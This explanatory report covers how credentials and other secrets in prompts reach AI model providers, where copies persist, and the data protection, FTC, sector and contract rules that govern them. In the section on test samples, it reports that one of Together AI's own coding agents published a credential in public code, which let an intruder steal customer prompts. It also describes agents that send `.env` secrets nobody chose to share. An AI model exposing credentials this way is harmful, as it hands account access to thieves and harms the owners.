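# Obligations of AI model providers toward secrets in the prompts they receive

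## How a secret reaches a model provider and where copies remain

A model provider is a company that runs an AI model for customers on its own or rented computers. Most business customers reach the model through an application programming interface (API), a paid connection that lets their programs send text to the model and receive text back. That text often contains secrets, meaning information that its owner wants few people to know, such as an unannounced merger, a patient's file, or a database password. The provider's obligations to the owners of these secrets come from data protection and security law, its contract with the customer, and promises in its documentation. They cover what the provider may store, which employees may read it, whether the provider may train on it, and what the provider must do if someone steals it or a court demands it. Applying any of these obligations requires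 knowing where a secret goes after it leaves the customer's machine.

### What a request contains

The prompt is everything the customer's software sends to the model in one request. The question a person typed is usually a small part of it. The software adds standing instructions, descriptions of the tools the model can call, the contents of attached files, and the conversation so far, because the model retains nothing between requests. Outside the prompt, the request also carries the customer's API key, which identifies the account to bill.

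An agent, a program that calls a model in a loop, adds much to its prompts that nobody typed. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the program lists the available tools, the model answers with a call to one of them, and the program runs the call and sends the result back. A coding agent's tools include shell commands on the developer's own machine, so the agent can generally open whatever the developer can. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes a debugging command that listed the running processes on a machine. One line of the listing contained a key to Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. The agent added the listing to its transcript, and the key went to the provider again on later turns.

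Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a failing test. Looking for the database settings, the agent opens `.env`, the text file where programmers conventionally keep a project's settings. The file contains an access key to the company's cloud account and the database password. The agent sends the contents with its next request and, since agents usually resend the whole conversation, with every later request too. If the file first appears in request 4 of a 40-request session, the provider receives both secrets 37 times. Some agents shorten the history as it grows, which can lower the number. Others leave the history on the provider's servers and send only what is new. The file then arrives once, but OpenAI, for example, keeps conversations stored this way until the customer deletes them.

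### Credentials and rotation

The cloud key and the database password are credentials, strings that give whoever holds them access to a system. The risk from a leaked credential depends heavily on how long it works. Passwords, API keys, cloud access keys and the private keys engineers use to log in to servers typically work until someone revokes them. Session tokens, which a website issues after a login, and the temporary keys that cloud services offer expire on their own, commonly within hours or days. Many systems treat a credential as a bearer token, which means they check the string and not the person presenting it. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) point out in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* that a long-lived credential therefore works just as well outside the session and the company it came from.

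Credentials differ from other confidential data because they grant permission. Xia and Park distinguish such values from those that identify a person, customer or project, such as a file path or an email address. A leaked customer list gives its reader information, while a leaked cloud key lets its reader act as the owner, or have a script do so. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, the security blogger hrbrmstr (2026) describes planting `.env` files with decoy Amazon cloud keys on a set of bait servers. On August 29, 2026, a machine in Tokyo took seventeen sets of keys, and within ten seconds somebody was trying them on Amazon's AI service.

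Those thieves collected files from web servers. For prompts, the best evidence is an experiment by the security company Dragos, published in November in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026). The team sent about two million prompts containing canary credentials, which are fakes whose use reveals who read them. Each credential appeared in only one request, so any later use pointed to one route. *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026), a summary for the secret-detection company GitGuardian, reports that thieves tested stolen cloud keys within a few hours of the request.

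The remedy is also peculiar to credentials. Rotation means replacing a credential with a new one and revoking the old, after which every stolen copy stops working, wherever it is. Nobody can do that for a medical record. The owner of the leaked cloud key does not need to find the copies or persuade anyone to delete them, but does need to learn of the leak, and soon. (Rotation does nothing about data that a thief has already fetched with the key.)

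Owners often fail to rotate leaked credentials. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that, of the credentials the company found in public code in 2022 and confirmed as working at the time, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and over 64% in January 2026. GitGuardian attributes this to teams' fear of breaking running systems. These figures cover only credentials that a program can check automatically, and 46% of the critical secrets the company finds have no such check. Still, a provider that finds a year-old key in a log has no grounds for assuming that it no longer works.

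### The path of one request

Request 4 in the example, the first to contain the `.env` file, leaves traces before any provider receives it. The agent usually keeps a transcript on the developer's machine, and the agent's maker may collect another. For example, *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) describes CAI, an open-source agent for security testing that sends a log of every session to its maker, Alias Robotics, unless the user turns this off. Kenney and colleagues add that copies can remain in the agent's memory store, in error messages, and in code that the model writes with the key inside it. A leaked credential may therefore have come from the customer's side even if the provider also received it.

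**Router.** Many customers send requests through a router, a service that takes requests through one interface and passes each to one of several model providers. Xie and colleagues explain that the router ends the customer's encrypted connection and opens a new one to the provider, so it holds the whole request as readable text. What remains there depends on the operator, who may keep only token counts for billing, log full requests, or steal the credentials in them. A request can also pass through more than one operator. According to McDaniel, Moore's team traced about 2,000 routes from customer to model and found routers that passed requests on to open marketplaces, where the cheapest seller received them. One router did not disclose that it used a marketplace. Several hundred routes ran through a system that the researchers could not identify, so nobody outside those routes can list the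 copies of a request sent along them.

**Front end.** The provider's outermost servers decrypt the request, check the customer's API key and pass the request on. Another company may run part of this layer. Cloudflare, a network company, decrypts traffic to OpenAI's American and European regional addresses within the region. Any copies that remain here are in operational logs. These usually record times, sizes and account numbers, but a verbose error message can include part of the prompt, and a careless setting can record the API key sent with it. NEAR AI, which hosts models for customers, disclosed in its *Security Incident Report* (2026) that logs had exposed the API keys of two customers.

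**Model memory.** The server holds the prompt in working memory while the model computes its answer. This copy disappears soon after the response, unless the server crashes and writes its memory to disk. It is usually the least worrying copy, but an intruder on the machine at the time could read it. On November 8, 2026, someone exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source software NEAR AI uses to run its models, and gained control of one server. The company concluded that the intruder could have watched requests as the server processed them, including requests in its confidential mode.

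**Prompt cache.** As a model reads a prompt, it computes a large set of intermediate numbers called key/value tensors. If the next request begins with the same text, the provider can reuse them and save most of the work. An agent's requests nearly always begin with the same text, so requests 5 to 40 of the example can all use the cached form of the `.env` lines. OpenAI may store these tensors for up to 24 hours, in encrypted form, on the machines that run the model. The tensors are not text, but a cautious provider will count them as a copy because it derives them from the text.

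An **abuse-monitoring log** is a temporary store of prompts and responses that a provider keeps to detect misuse. For ordinary API traffic, it is the most likely place to find the secret as text days later. OpenAI generates these logs by default for all API use and keeps them for up to 30 days, with exceptions that can shorten or lengthen that period. The logs can also hold material derived from the prompt, such as the results of automatic classifiers. If a provider logs each request in full, the 37 requests in the example leave 37 copies of the database password, and all of them must be deleted to remove it from the log.

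**Stored features.** Some services work only if the provider keeps data. For example, a customer may upload files for later use, submit a batch of requests to run overnight, or let the model run code in a container, a temporary computer on the provider's side. OpenAI keeps files and batches until the customer deletes them, and container data until the container expires. It lists files and batches as ineligible for zero data retention (ZDR), an arrangement by which the provider does not store prompts or responses after answering. An agent that only reads `.env` on a laptop creates none of these copies, but a developer who uploads the whole project folder creates one immediately, probably without noticing that the file is in it.

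**Safety review.** When a classifier flags a request, a copy can move from the log to a queue where employees or contractors read it. The reviewer sees the whole context, so someone checking a session flagged for a port scan also sees any cloud key in it. ZDR does not always prevent this. OpenAI reserves the right, after written notice, to retain and review flagged content from particular customers on particular models. It also holds images that may show child sexual abuse for manual review, regardless of the customer's settings.

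**Test samples.** Engineers like to test new software on samples of real traffic, which can outlive the logs they came from. Together AI's *Security event* (2026) notified customers that some prompts they had sent to its hosted models in June and July 2026 had been stolen. According to Faisal's *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (2026), the company had collected samples from requests to three models for testing and put them in a private repository at Hugging Face, another company's platform for sharing models and data. One of Together AI's own coding agents then published a credential to that repository in public code. The samples that the intruder downloaded from this secondary copy included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted.

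**Training sets.** If a provider trains on prompts, a copy that would otherwise have expired becomes part of a dataset that engineers may keep and reuse for years. OpenAI has not trained on API data by default since March 2023, while consumer services may do so unless the user opts out. Agent makers also have their own datasets. Alias Robotics turned its CAI logs into a training corpus of 26 million prompts for partners and customers, and Mayoral-Vilches describes removing API keys as a step on the recipient's side. A trained model can reproduce rare strings it has memorised. *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (2026) recovered credentials from three deployed models, but each key also appeared in public code on GitHub, which is the more likely source.

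**Backups.** Any of the stores above may have a backup. A backup made while the log still held the password keeps the password until the backup expires, which may be long after the password is deleted from the live system.

### How often it happens

Nobody has published a count of the secrets in a large provider's traffic. The biggest counts cover public code. GitGuardian found 28,649,024 new secrets in public GitHub commits (recorded changes to a project's code) in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Commits grew by 43%, so the number of secrets per commit fell slightly. Commits made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a leak rate of 3.2%, against 1.5% for all public commits. GitGuardian warns against blaming the tool alone, since a developer decides what to accept and publish. Claude Code users may also build different kinds of software from other developers, and software that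 connects to many outside services has more keys to leak.

GitGuardian sells secret detection and benefits when the problem looks large. Kenney and colleagues treat its figures as a vendor's measurement that depends on what the detectors cover and how the company removes duplicates. The series supports their caution, since for 2024 they cite a count of 23.8 million, but the chart in the 2026 edition shows about 21 million.

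A more basic limit is that these figures cover commits, not prompts. Careful developers exclude `.env` from their commits, but an agent on the same machine can still read it, so the figures could understate what reaches model providers. Shai-Hulud 2, an attack in late 2025 that stole credentials from developers' computers and build servers, gives some idea of what an agent could reach. Of the 6,943 compromised machines that GitGuardian analysed, 44% held more than ten secrets.

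One of two studies that looked at prompts directly, by Mayoral-Vilches, searched 230,935 CAI sessions from March 2025 to May 2026 and found at least one pasted credential in 1,059 of them, or 0.46%. The most common form was a block of `.env` lines. Session tokens appeared in 572 sessions, OpenAI project keys in 256, and Amazon access keys in only 37. A single GitHub token appeared 1,023 times across three sessions of one user. Because the logs record full requests with their history, resending could explain that count, but so could the user pasting the same line repeatedly. The abstract's statement that users "routinely" paste live credentials is hard to reconcile with a rate of about one session in 200. The users are also unusual, since they are security testers who handle credentials for a living and have accepted a tool that logs their requests.

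*WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) looked for secrets in 82,843 conversations between ordinary users and ChatGPT, all containing code written by the model. The conversations came from a public collection dating from April 2023 to May 2024. A pattern search found 1,380 conversations with something resembling a secret. A classifier discarded the obvious placeholders, and the authors read the remaining 209 conversations by hand. They found real secrets in 111. In 84 of those, about 0.1% of the 82,843 conversations, the user had supplied the secret, and these contained 34 distinct keys. The true number is probably higher, because the search relied on a list of patterns and the classifier was trained on artificial examples.

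At these rates, roughly 1,000 to 4,600 of every million sessions would contain a credential. This range is a rough guide at best, because the ChatGPT conversations predate the wide use of agents that open files by themselves, and the CAI figure mainly counts what people pasted. Neither source measures how often an agent sends a provider a credential that no person chose to send, as in the `.env` example.

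## Working out which data protection and security laws apply

Data protection statutes cover information about people, but many of the credentials in prompts belong to programs. How long a provider may keep a secret therefore depends first on whether the secret relates to a person. If it does, the provider's duties depend on whether it holds the secret for the customer or for its own purposes. If the secret does not relate to a person, most of the general statutes do not apply, and its owner has to rely on promises, contracts and industry-specific rules.

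### Whether the secret is personal data

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. A person can be identified indirectly, for example through an identification number or an online identifier. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that information relates to a person when its content, purpose or effect links it to that person.

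Suppose a prompt contains the login `maria.keller`, which belongs to an employee of the customer, and its password. The password is a meaningless string, but anyone who has it can act in Keller's name, and that effect is enough to make it Keller's personal data. By contrast, the GDPR does not cover a key that a backup program uses to write to a storage account, because the key relates to a company and a program, not to any person.

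Many keys are hard to classify as personal data. Amazon's cloud usually attaches a long-lived access key to a user in the customer's account, which may be a program called `backup-job` or a person called `maria.keller`. The key does not contain the name. Whoever holds the complete key can look the name up through an Amazon function, but that means logging in with somebody else's credential. In *Breyer* (2016), the Court of Justice counted only the means of identification that someone is reasonably likely to use, and excluded means the law prohibits. In September 2025, in a case brought by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the Court added that data with names replaced by codes is not necessarily personal data for everyone who holds it. On this reasoning, the key alone is probably not personal data for a model provider that cannot lawfully test it. It is personal data for the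 customer, who can look up the user, and a cautious provider will accept the customer's classification.

The rest of the prompt often determines whether the GDPR applies. Coding sessions are full of personal data, such as the developer's name in a file path or colleagues' email addresses in the project history, so the GDPR applies to nearly any log that holds such sessions. Encrypting the log, restricting access to it or deleting it after 30 days incidentally protects any machine key in it. But if a provider strips out names and email addresses and keeps the remaining text for years, the GDPR may no longer apply to that text while the key in it still works.

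### Who is controller and who is processor

The GDPR assigns duties by role. The controller decides the "how and why" of processing personal data, according to *Data controller or data processor* by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where national regulators agree on common guidance. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. When a company sends prompts through a paid API, the company is normally the controller and the model provider its processor.

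A model's data processor can depend on where the customer buys it. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic is the processor for its own API, for its platform on Amazon's cloud and for Claude in Microsoft Foundry. The cloud company is the processor for Claude on Amazon Bedrock and for the version that Google manages. To find out who holds a leaked password, an engineer therefore needs both the model's name and the address the agent sent the password to.

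The customer may itself be a processor, like a software contractor working on a client's systems. The model provider is then a subprocessor, and Article 28 of the GDPR requires the client's written authorisation for it, which can be specific or general. With a general authorisation, the contractor must announce changes so that the client can object. The contractor also remains fully liable to the client if the subprocessor fails to meet its data protection obligations. Routers are in the same position. Moore's team found that one router did not disclose its use of an open marketplace. If that router handled European personal data as a processor, it would have trouble meeting these conditions, because it could not give notice of a subprocessor while concealing it.

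A consumer who asks a chatbot about a family matter has no obligations under the GDPR, because the law exempts purely personal or household activity. The exemption does not cover the company that runs the chatbot, which is normally the controller because no business customer decides the purposes of the processing.

#### When a processor becomes a controller

Under Article 28(10), a processor that breaches the GDPR by deciding the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing. Bird & Bird's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on controllers and processors*, a law firm's commentary on the 2020 draft guidance, explains that a company that uses the data for its own purposes is a controller regardless of its contract. The final text, the EDPB's *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021), separates essential means from non-essential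 ones. A processor may choose its software and many security details, but which data to process, how long to process it, and who gets access are essential means that the controller must decide.

A provider that trains its next general model on customers' prompts is easy to classify as a controller, because it does so for itself. Abuse monitoring is harder to classify. A provider can argue that it monitors as a processor, because the customer accepted monitoring as part of the service and a processor has to keep its service secure anyway. But the provider decides what counts as misuse, how long to keep the text and which employees read it, and it may use what it finds to close the customer's account. An investigation of the customer is hard to describe as work on the customer's behalf. The argument for controller status is stronger where staff read flagged prompts to enforce the provider's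 own rules, and weaker where an automatic filter only blocks attacks on the service.

Anthropic's newest models raise the same problem. The company does not retain conversation content by default, but it requires 30 days' retention for a group of "Covered Models" that includes Claude Fable 5.2. A customer that chooses such a model accepts the period, and the Board's guidance allows a processor to offer a standard service that the controller approves. So the processor label can survive a fixed period, provided the customer knows what it is approving and the provider does nothing else with the text. (Anthropic undertakes not to train on retained data without express permission.)

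Switching the monitoring off can avoid the argument. The EDPS's *Data protection notice* (2026) for GPT@EC, an AI service for staff of the EU institutions, says that the cloud provider's abuse monitoring is disabled and that GPT@EC relies on a separate service. The cloud provider stores neither prompts nor answers, and its contract restricts it from viewing them. Other customers may not be able to negotiate the same terms, since few have the bargaining power of an EU institution.

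The role can thus change from one copy of a prompt to the next. A&O Shearman's *Parliament publishes study on interplay between AI Act and digital frameworks* describes a checklist in which the EDPS recommends determining and documenting the roles for each distinct processing operation. Its audience is EU institutions, but the method suits any provider. Applied to the places where copies of a prompt remain, it gives roughly this result:

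| What the provider does with the prompt | Who decides the purpose | Likely role of the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Computes an answer and caches the prompt for the next request | Customer | Processor |
| Stores files or batches that the customer uploads | Customer | Processor |
| Logs traffic and reviews it for misuse | Provider, with the customer's agreement | Disputed; controller if it enforces its own rules |
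| Copies samples to test its own software | Usually the provider | Controller, unless the customer ordered the test |
| Trains its own models | Provider | Controller |
| Answers a private person in a consumer app | Provider | Controller |

A provider that becomes a controller needs its own legal basis under Article 6, and if it reuses data for a new purpose, it must check that the new purpose is compatible with the original one or obtain consent. Article 14 requires it to inform people whose data it got from somebody else within a month, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Maria Keller probably doesn't know that the employer's coding agent sent the password to a model provider. The provider has no practical way to tell each such person, so it would have to rely on the exception and publish the information instead.

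The usual legal basis would be legitimate interest, which requires a real and precisely defined interest, processing that is necessary for it, and a balance that does not favour the individual. Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* reports that the Board has accepted threat detection and the development of an AI model as possible interests. These examples come from draft guidelines published on July 7, 2026. Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board’s Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026) describes them as covering data taken from the internet. They do not address prompts, so they help only with identifying an interest. A working password counts heavily against the provider in the balance, because the provider has no use for it that could justify the danger to its owner.

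### What the GDPR requires once it applies

The GDPR can apply to providers based outside Europe. It covers a provider with an establishment in the EU whose activities involve processing personal data, and a provider outside the EU that offers services to people there. A provider that falls under neither rule will still take on most of the same duties through its contracts with European customers, because Article 28 allows a controller to use only processors that give sufficient guarantees.

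Article 5(1)(c), the principle of data minimisation, limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose. Repairing a failing test rarely requires a colleague's password, so sending one is primarily a failure by the customer, who is the controller for the request. The provider is responsible for minimisation where it is itself a controller. If its purpose is to catch misuse, Article 5(2) requires it to be able to show why it needs the readable text of every prompt rather than, for example, only those a classifier flagged.

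Article 5(1)(e) limits storage to the time the purpose requires but doesn't set a number of days. The 30-day period common among model providers is an industry habit, and a regulator could find it too long for one purpose and acceptable for another. A provider that keeps logs for 30 days therefore needs a defensible reason, such as that investigations usually begin within that time, and a competitor's use of the same figure is not enough.

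Article 28 requires a written contract between controller and processor. The contract must require the processor to act only on documented instructions, bind its staff to confidentiality, help the controller answer requests from individuals, delete or return the data when the service ends, and allow audits. The next section covers how providers draft these terms.

Article 32 of the GDPR applies directly to controllers and processors, regardless of their contract. They must take security measures appropriate to the risk, such as encryption and regular testing. People with access to personal data may process it only on the controller's instructions, unless the law requires otherwise.

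The closest precedent for credentials is a case against Meta. In March 2019 the company told the Irish Data Protection Commission that it had inadvertently stored some social media users' passwords on internal systems as readable text (Irish Data Protection Commission, 2024). Meta had not made the passwords available to outsiders (SCL, *Irish Data Protection Commission fines Meta Ireland €91 million*, 2024). The regulator nevertheless fined it €91 million in September 2024, partly for failures in reporting and documenting the incident. A company can therefore breach its security duty even if nobody steals the data.

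An abuse-monitoring log in readable form resembles the Meta case, because it holds passwords as text on internal systems and employees can search it. Meta, however, collected the passwords on purpose and could have stored only hashes, which are one-way codes that let a system check a password without keeping it. A model provider receives passwords it never asked for, mixed into other text, and does not know which strings are passwords until it looks. But Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, and providers know that credentials arrive regularly. A provider that lets hundreds of employees search raw prompts would therefore struggle to argue that it did not expect one of them to find a password.

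Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased, for instance when the controller no longer needs it or has processed it unlawfully. The controller may refuse if the law requires it to keep the data or if it needs the data for legal claims. Keller would send the request to the employer. Article 19 then requires the employer to tell recipients, including the model provider, about the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Logs kept for 30 days will often be deleted before these steps are complete, so the right matters most for copies without an expiry date, such as test samples and training sets. Changing the password is quicker than having it erased.

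### Pending changes in the EU

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. One amendment would have changed the definition of personal data. According to Lexgo's *The Digital Omnibus GDPR update*, information would not be personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the person. A model provider could have used this definition to argue that the GDPR did not cover its handling of a named engineer's key, or of a whole log without names. The EDPB and the EDPS opposed the change in a joint opinion of February 10, 2026.

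The member states then rejected it when they settled their position on October 21 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they kept the existing definition and added standards for pseudonymisation, the replacement of names with codes. According to a Council paper, a new Article 29a would move part of the GDPR's preamble into its binding text, including the reference to means reasonably likely to be used for identification. This would write the reasoning of *Breyer* into the articles and leave the analysis of access keys much as it is.

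None of this is law yet. When White's report appeared on October 22, negotiations between the institutions were still waiting for the European Parliament's position. *Ranking*, by the privacy campaign group noyb, covers more than 1,000 proposed amendments on the GDPR and electronic privacy that Parliament has to settle. Providers should base their plans on the current text.

A separate simplification of the EU's AI rules is further along. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval in June, but those rules mostly concern AI systems, not the secrets customers send them. The EDPB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) announced joint guidelines with the Commission, planned for 2026, on how the AI Act and data protection law fit together. There is still no guidance specifically on credentials in prompts, so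 regulators would have to reason from the general articles and from cases like Meta's.

### Promises and reasonable security in the United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. The closest law is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers a statement or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who act reasonably and matters to their decisions. If a provider advertises that it deletes prompts after 30 days but its engineers keep samples for a year, the FTC can treat the false statement as a violation, even though no federal statute sets a 30-day limit.

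This route matters for credentials because it applies even when a prompt contains no personal data. A promise to delete prompts covers everything in them, including a key that does not identify anyone.

In January 2024, FTC staff wrote that "model-as-a-service" companies, their term for model providers, must keep their commitments wherever they make them, including in promotional material and online marketplaces. They added that leaving out a material fact could be as serious as making a false statement. Business customers may reveal internal documents and their own users' data to these companies, and the staff included small businesses and enterprise users among those whose privacy was at stake. They also noted that the agency had ordered companies to delete models built with unlawfully obtained data. A month later, FTC officials warned companies against collecting data under one set of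 privacy commitments and then unilaterally abandoning them, according to Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024). They cited the genetic testing company 1Health, which the agency had accused of widening its data sharing without telling customers.

Both posts were staff statements that created no new rule, and they predate the change in the agency's leadership in January 2025. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review earlier investigations and orders that might burden AI innovation. In December the agency set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool. The press reported in 2023 that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, but the agency had filed no public complaint by the end of 2025.

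The FTC continued to pursue ordinary data security cases in the meantime. In 2025 it finalized an order against the web host GoDaddy, which it had accused of lax security and of misleading customers about it, and brought a case against Illuminate Education after a hacker got in with a former employee's credentials. The change of policy therefore offers little protection to a provider that breaks a plain promise about prompts. But it makes more ambitious remedies, such as ordering a provider to delete a model, harder to predict.

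Even if a company has made no promise about security, the FTC can act against poor security as an unfair practice. It must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. A federal appeals court accepted the use of this power for data security in a 2015 case against the hotel company Wyndham. In 2018 another appeals court overturned an order against the laboratory LabMD because its demand for a reasonable security programme was too vague to enforce. The FTC has also treated exposed credentials as a serious security problem, as in its complaint against Uber, where an intruder used an Amazon access key that an engineer had posted on GitHub. In all three cases, however, the injury was the exposure of people's data.

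Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so the owner of a leaked key cannot sue under it. A first violation usually leads to an order, often lasting 20 years, and the company generally faces civil penalties only if it breaks the order.

#### State security laws

Many states require reasonable security for defined kinds of information. California Civil Code section 1798.81.5 applies to a business that owns, licenses or maintains personal information about a California resident, which can include a provider holding customers' prompts. Its definition of personal information includes a username or email address combined with a password that permits access to an online account. Keller's login and password would qualify if Keller lives in California. An API key alone would not, because it has no username and may not relate to any resident. New York's SHIELD Act covers a similar combination of username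 and password.

The California Consumer Privacy Act also lets residents seek statutory damages if poor security leads to the theft of their unencrypted email address together with the password for the account. The damages were originally $100 to $750 per person per incident, and the state adjusts the range for inflation. This right to sue is narrower than the duty, because it does not cover a username that is not an email address. States also have consumer protection laws against deception. In many states, customers as well as the attorney general can sue under these laws, though whether business customers can do so varies by state.

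### Health, finance and China

Industry-specific rules usually bind the customer first and reach the model provider as the customer's supplier. Some cover more than personal data.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Information covered | Consequence for a secret in a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Security Rule (US, health) | Health care providers, insurers and the companies that handle patient data for them | Electronic health information that identifies a patient | The provider needs a business associate agreement before it receives patient data. A key alone is not patient data, but the customer must protect keys that open patient records. |
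| Safeguards Rule (US, finance) | Non-bank financial companies under the FTC, such as mortgage lenders | Customers' nonpublic personal information | The company must choose capable suppliers and hold them to security terms. |
| 23 NYCRR 500 (New York, finance) | Companies licensed by the state's financial regulator | Personal data, and business information whose disclosure would seriously harm the company | A machine key can qualify. The company must set security requirements for its suppliers. |
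| DORA (EU, finance, since January 2025) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Data in general, including personal data | Contracts with technology suppliers must cover confidentiality, so a machine key falls within them. |
| Interim measures on generative AI, Article 11 (China, since August 2023) | Providers of generative AI services to the public in China | Users' input and usage records | The provider must protect the input and may not unlawfully pass it to others. |

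Under the health rules, coverage can differ between a single provider's products and tools. Anthropic offers the required agreement for its API, but the agreement does not cover Claude Code or many tools that work under zero data retention. Anthropic warns that a request can succeed even if the agreement does not cover it. A hospital developer with a signed API agreement could therefore send health data through an uncovered product if their agent opens a settings file and then a table of patients.

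Article 11 of the Chinese measures requires providers to protect users' input information and usage records, whether or not they contain personal data. Providers may not collect unnecessary personal information, unlawfully keep records that could identify the user, or unlawfully give input to others. They must also handle individuals' requests to see, correct or delete their personal information. The measures count a company that offers its model through an API as a provider, but they do not cover services that are not open to the public. A machine key in a prompt is input, so providers must protect it and may not unlawfully pass it on. The ban on keeping records may not apply to the key, because that ban covers only records that could identify the user.

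The NIS2 directive, a European law of 2022, also applies when no personal data is involved. It requires cloud services and other important operators to manage the risks to their systems. A model provider may qualify as a cloud service, depending on how it delivers its models. It would then have to secure the servers that hold its logs, but the directive does not limit what it may log. Enforcement relies mainly on national authorities, not on claims by the owners of stolen keys.

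### The two secrets in the `.env` file

The developer's `.env` file contained a cloud access key and a database password. If the key belongs to a user named after the developer, and the file gives that name, the key is personal data for a European company under the GDPR. The company is then its controller and the provider its processor, Article 32 applies to the copies in the provider's log, and the developer can ask for them to be erased. If the provider copies the log into a test set for its own software, it probably becomes a controller of that copy and has to justify it separately. The result is less certain in California, because the statute mentions passwords and a court would have to decide whether a secret access key counts as one.

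The database password belongs to an account called `app`, which every copy of the company's program uses, so it identifies nobody. If the database holds customer records, Article 32 of the GDPR requires the company to keep the password safe, and the company should think hard before letting an agent send it anywhere. The provider processes the password as a string and has no part in running the database, so it is difficult to hold the provider responsible under the GDPR for those records. If a thief took the password from the provider's log and copied the records, the company would have suffered a personal data breach and would have the notification duties covered in "Responding when stored prompts are stolen".

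If the password instead opens a database of machine readings with no people in it, and the prompt contains no names, neither the GDPR nor California's security statute applies to the password. Criminal law punishes a thief who uses it, and the US Stored Communications Act limits whom some providers may disclose it to, but neither requires the provider to secure the log that contains it. Trade secret law mainly applies to people who improperly take, use or disclose a secret, so it is a poor fit for a provider that merely stored one carelessly, and American courts have disagreed about whether a password can be a trade secret. A negligence claim in the United States often fails when the only loss is financial. Unless the company that sent the password works in a regulated industry or the provider has broken a public promise, the company has to rely on its contract, and a developer who signed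 up with a credit card will usually have accepted the provider's standard terms.

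## Dividing responsibility in the contract

A provider's standard business terms bind a customer as soon as it clicks to accept them or starts using the service. The standard agreements of OpenAI and Anthropic have no clause on credentials in prompts, so a database password in a `.env` file sent to the model falls under general clauses that cover all text. OpenAI does forbid customers from buying, selling or transferring its own API keys, and xAI (2025), the maker of the Grok models, requires customers to make their staff keep xAI passwords strictly confidential.

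### Confidentiality and its exceptions

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and OpenAI's services agreement both define "Customer Content" as the inputs that the customer or its users submit and the outputs they receive. Both agreements classify all of it as the customer's confidential information. The company in the `.env` example does not have to mark the file as secret, or even know that the agent sent it, for the agreements to treat it as confidential.

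Anthropic may use confidential information only to exercise its rights and perform its obligations under the agreement. It may share the information only with employees, agents and advisers who need it and who owe a similar duty of confidentiality. OpenAI accepts nearly the same limits and lists its permitted purposes for customer content: providing the service, complying with the law, enforcing its policies and preventing abuse. The last two purposes give it a contractual basis for the abuse-monitoring log.

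Both providers owe reasonable care, and Anthropic must also protect the content as it protects its own confidential information. A provider that meets this standard but still loses a log to a skilled intruder has not broken the clause. The customer would have to show what the provider did wrong, but the provider holds most of the evidence.

The confidentiality exceptions suit business plans better than credentials. Neither provider has to keep information confidential if it becomes public through no fault of the provider. This exception may cover a key that a developer once committed to a public repository, even if the key still works, and GitGuardian's figures show that many such keys work for years. If the provider later leaked the key itself, it could argue that it had broken no promise. The customer could reply that one string among millions of commits is hardly public knowledge. Both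 agreements also allow disclosure that the law requires, usually after notice to the customer.

OpenAI also makes a separate security commitment. Its 2023 *Business Terms* listed specific measures, such as multi-factor authentication for employees, but the services agreement that replaced them in 2025 refers to another document, which OpenAI may update. If an update materially weakens security as a whole, the customer may end the agreement but has five business days to give notice. Beta services do not go through the same security measures and audits, and OpenAI accepts no liability for them. These much weaker terms cover any secrets a developer sends to a beta coding agent, such as those in a project's `.env` file.

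### Personal data and subprocessors

The data processing agreement that the GDPR requires is an addendum to the main contract and covers less. In OpenAI's (2025) addendum, which took effect on January 1, 2026, "Customer Data" means only personal data. The term is easy to confuse with "Customer Content", which covers all content, personal or not.

Under the addendum, OpenAI must tell the customer about a personal data breach without undue delay, but the main agreement contains no such duty for other content. If a thief copied a prompt that held only the `app` database password and some code without names, neither document would oblige OpenAI to warn the company. Without a warning, the company could not know that it needed to rotate the password. If the prompt also contained personal data, as most coding sessions do, the addendum would require OpenAI to notify the company.

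The addendum also governs subprocessors. OpenAI asks customers for a general authorisation to use them, as does Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum*. OpenAI can announce a new subprocessor in a blog post, and customers who want an email must subscribe. Customers then have 30 days to object, and if the two sides find no solution, either may end the affected services. OpenAI remains liable for its subprocessors, within the limits of the main agreement. Subprocessors are often large companies. For example, tracker StackPosture's June list, *Anthropic subprocessors* (2026), includes Google, Amazon and Microsoft as infrastructure suppliers for all of Anthropic's products.

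### Inputs the customer must not send

OpenAI bars patient data unless the customer has signed its healthcare addendum, and bars material that needs a government export licence. Both OpenAI and Anthropic require customers to warrant that they have all the rights and permissions needed to submit their inputs. A company that sends its own cloud key keeps this promise, but a contractor who sends a client's key may break it if the client has forbidden sharing. The contractor would then be in breach towards both the client and the provider.

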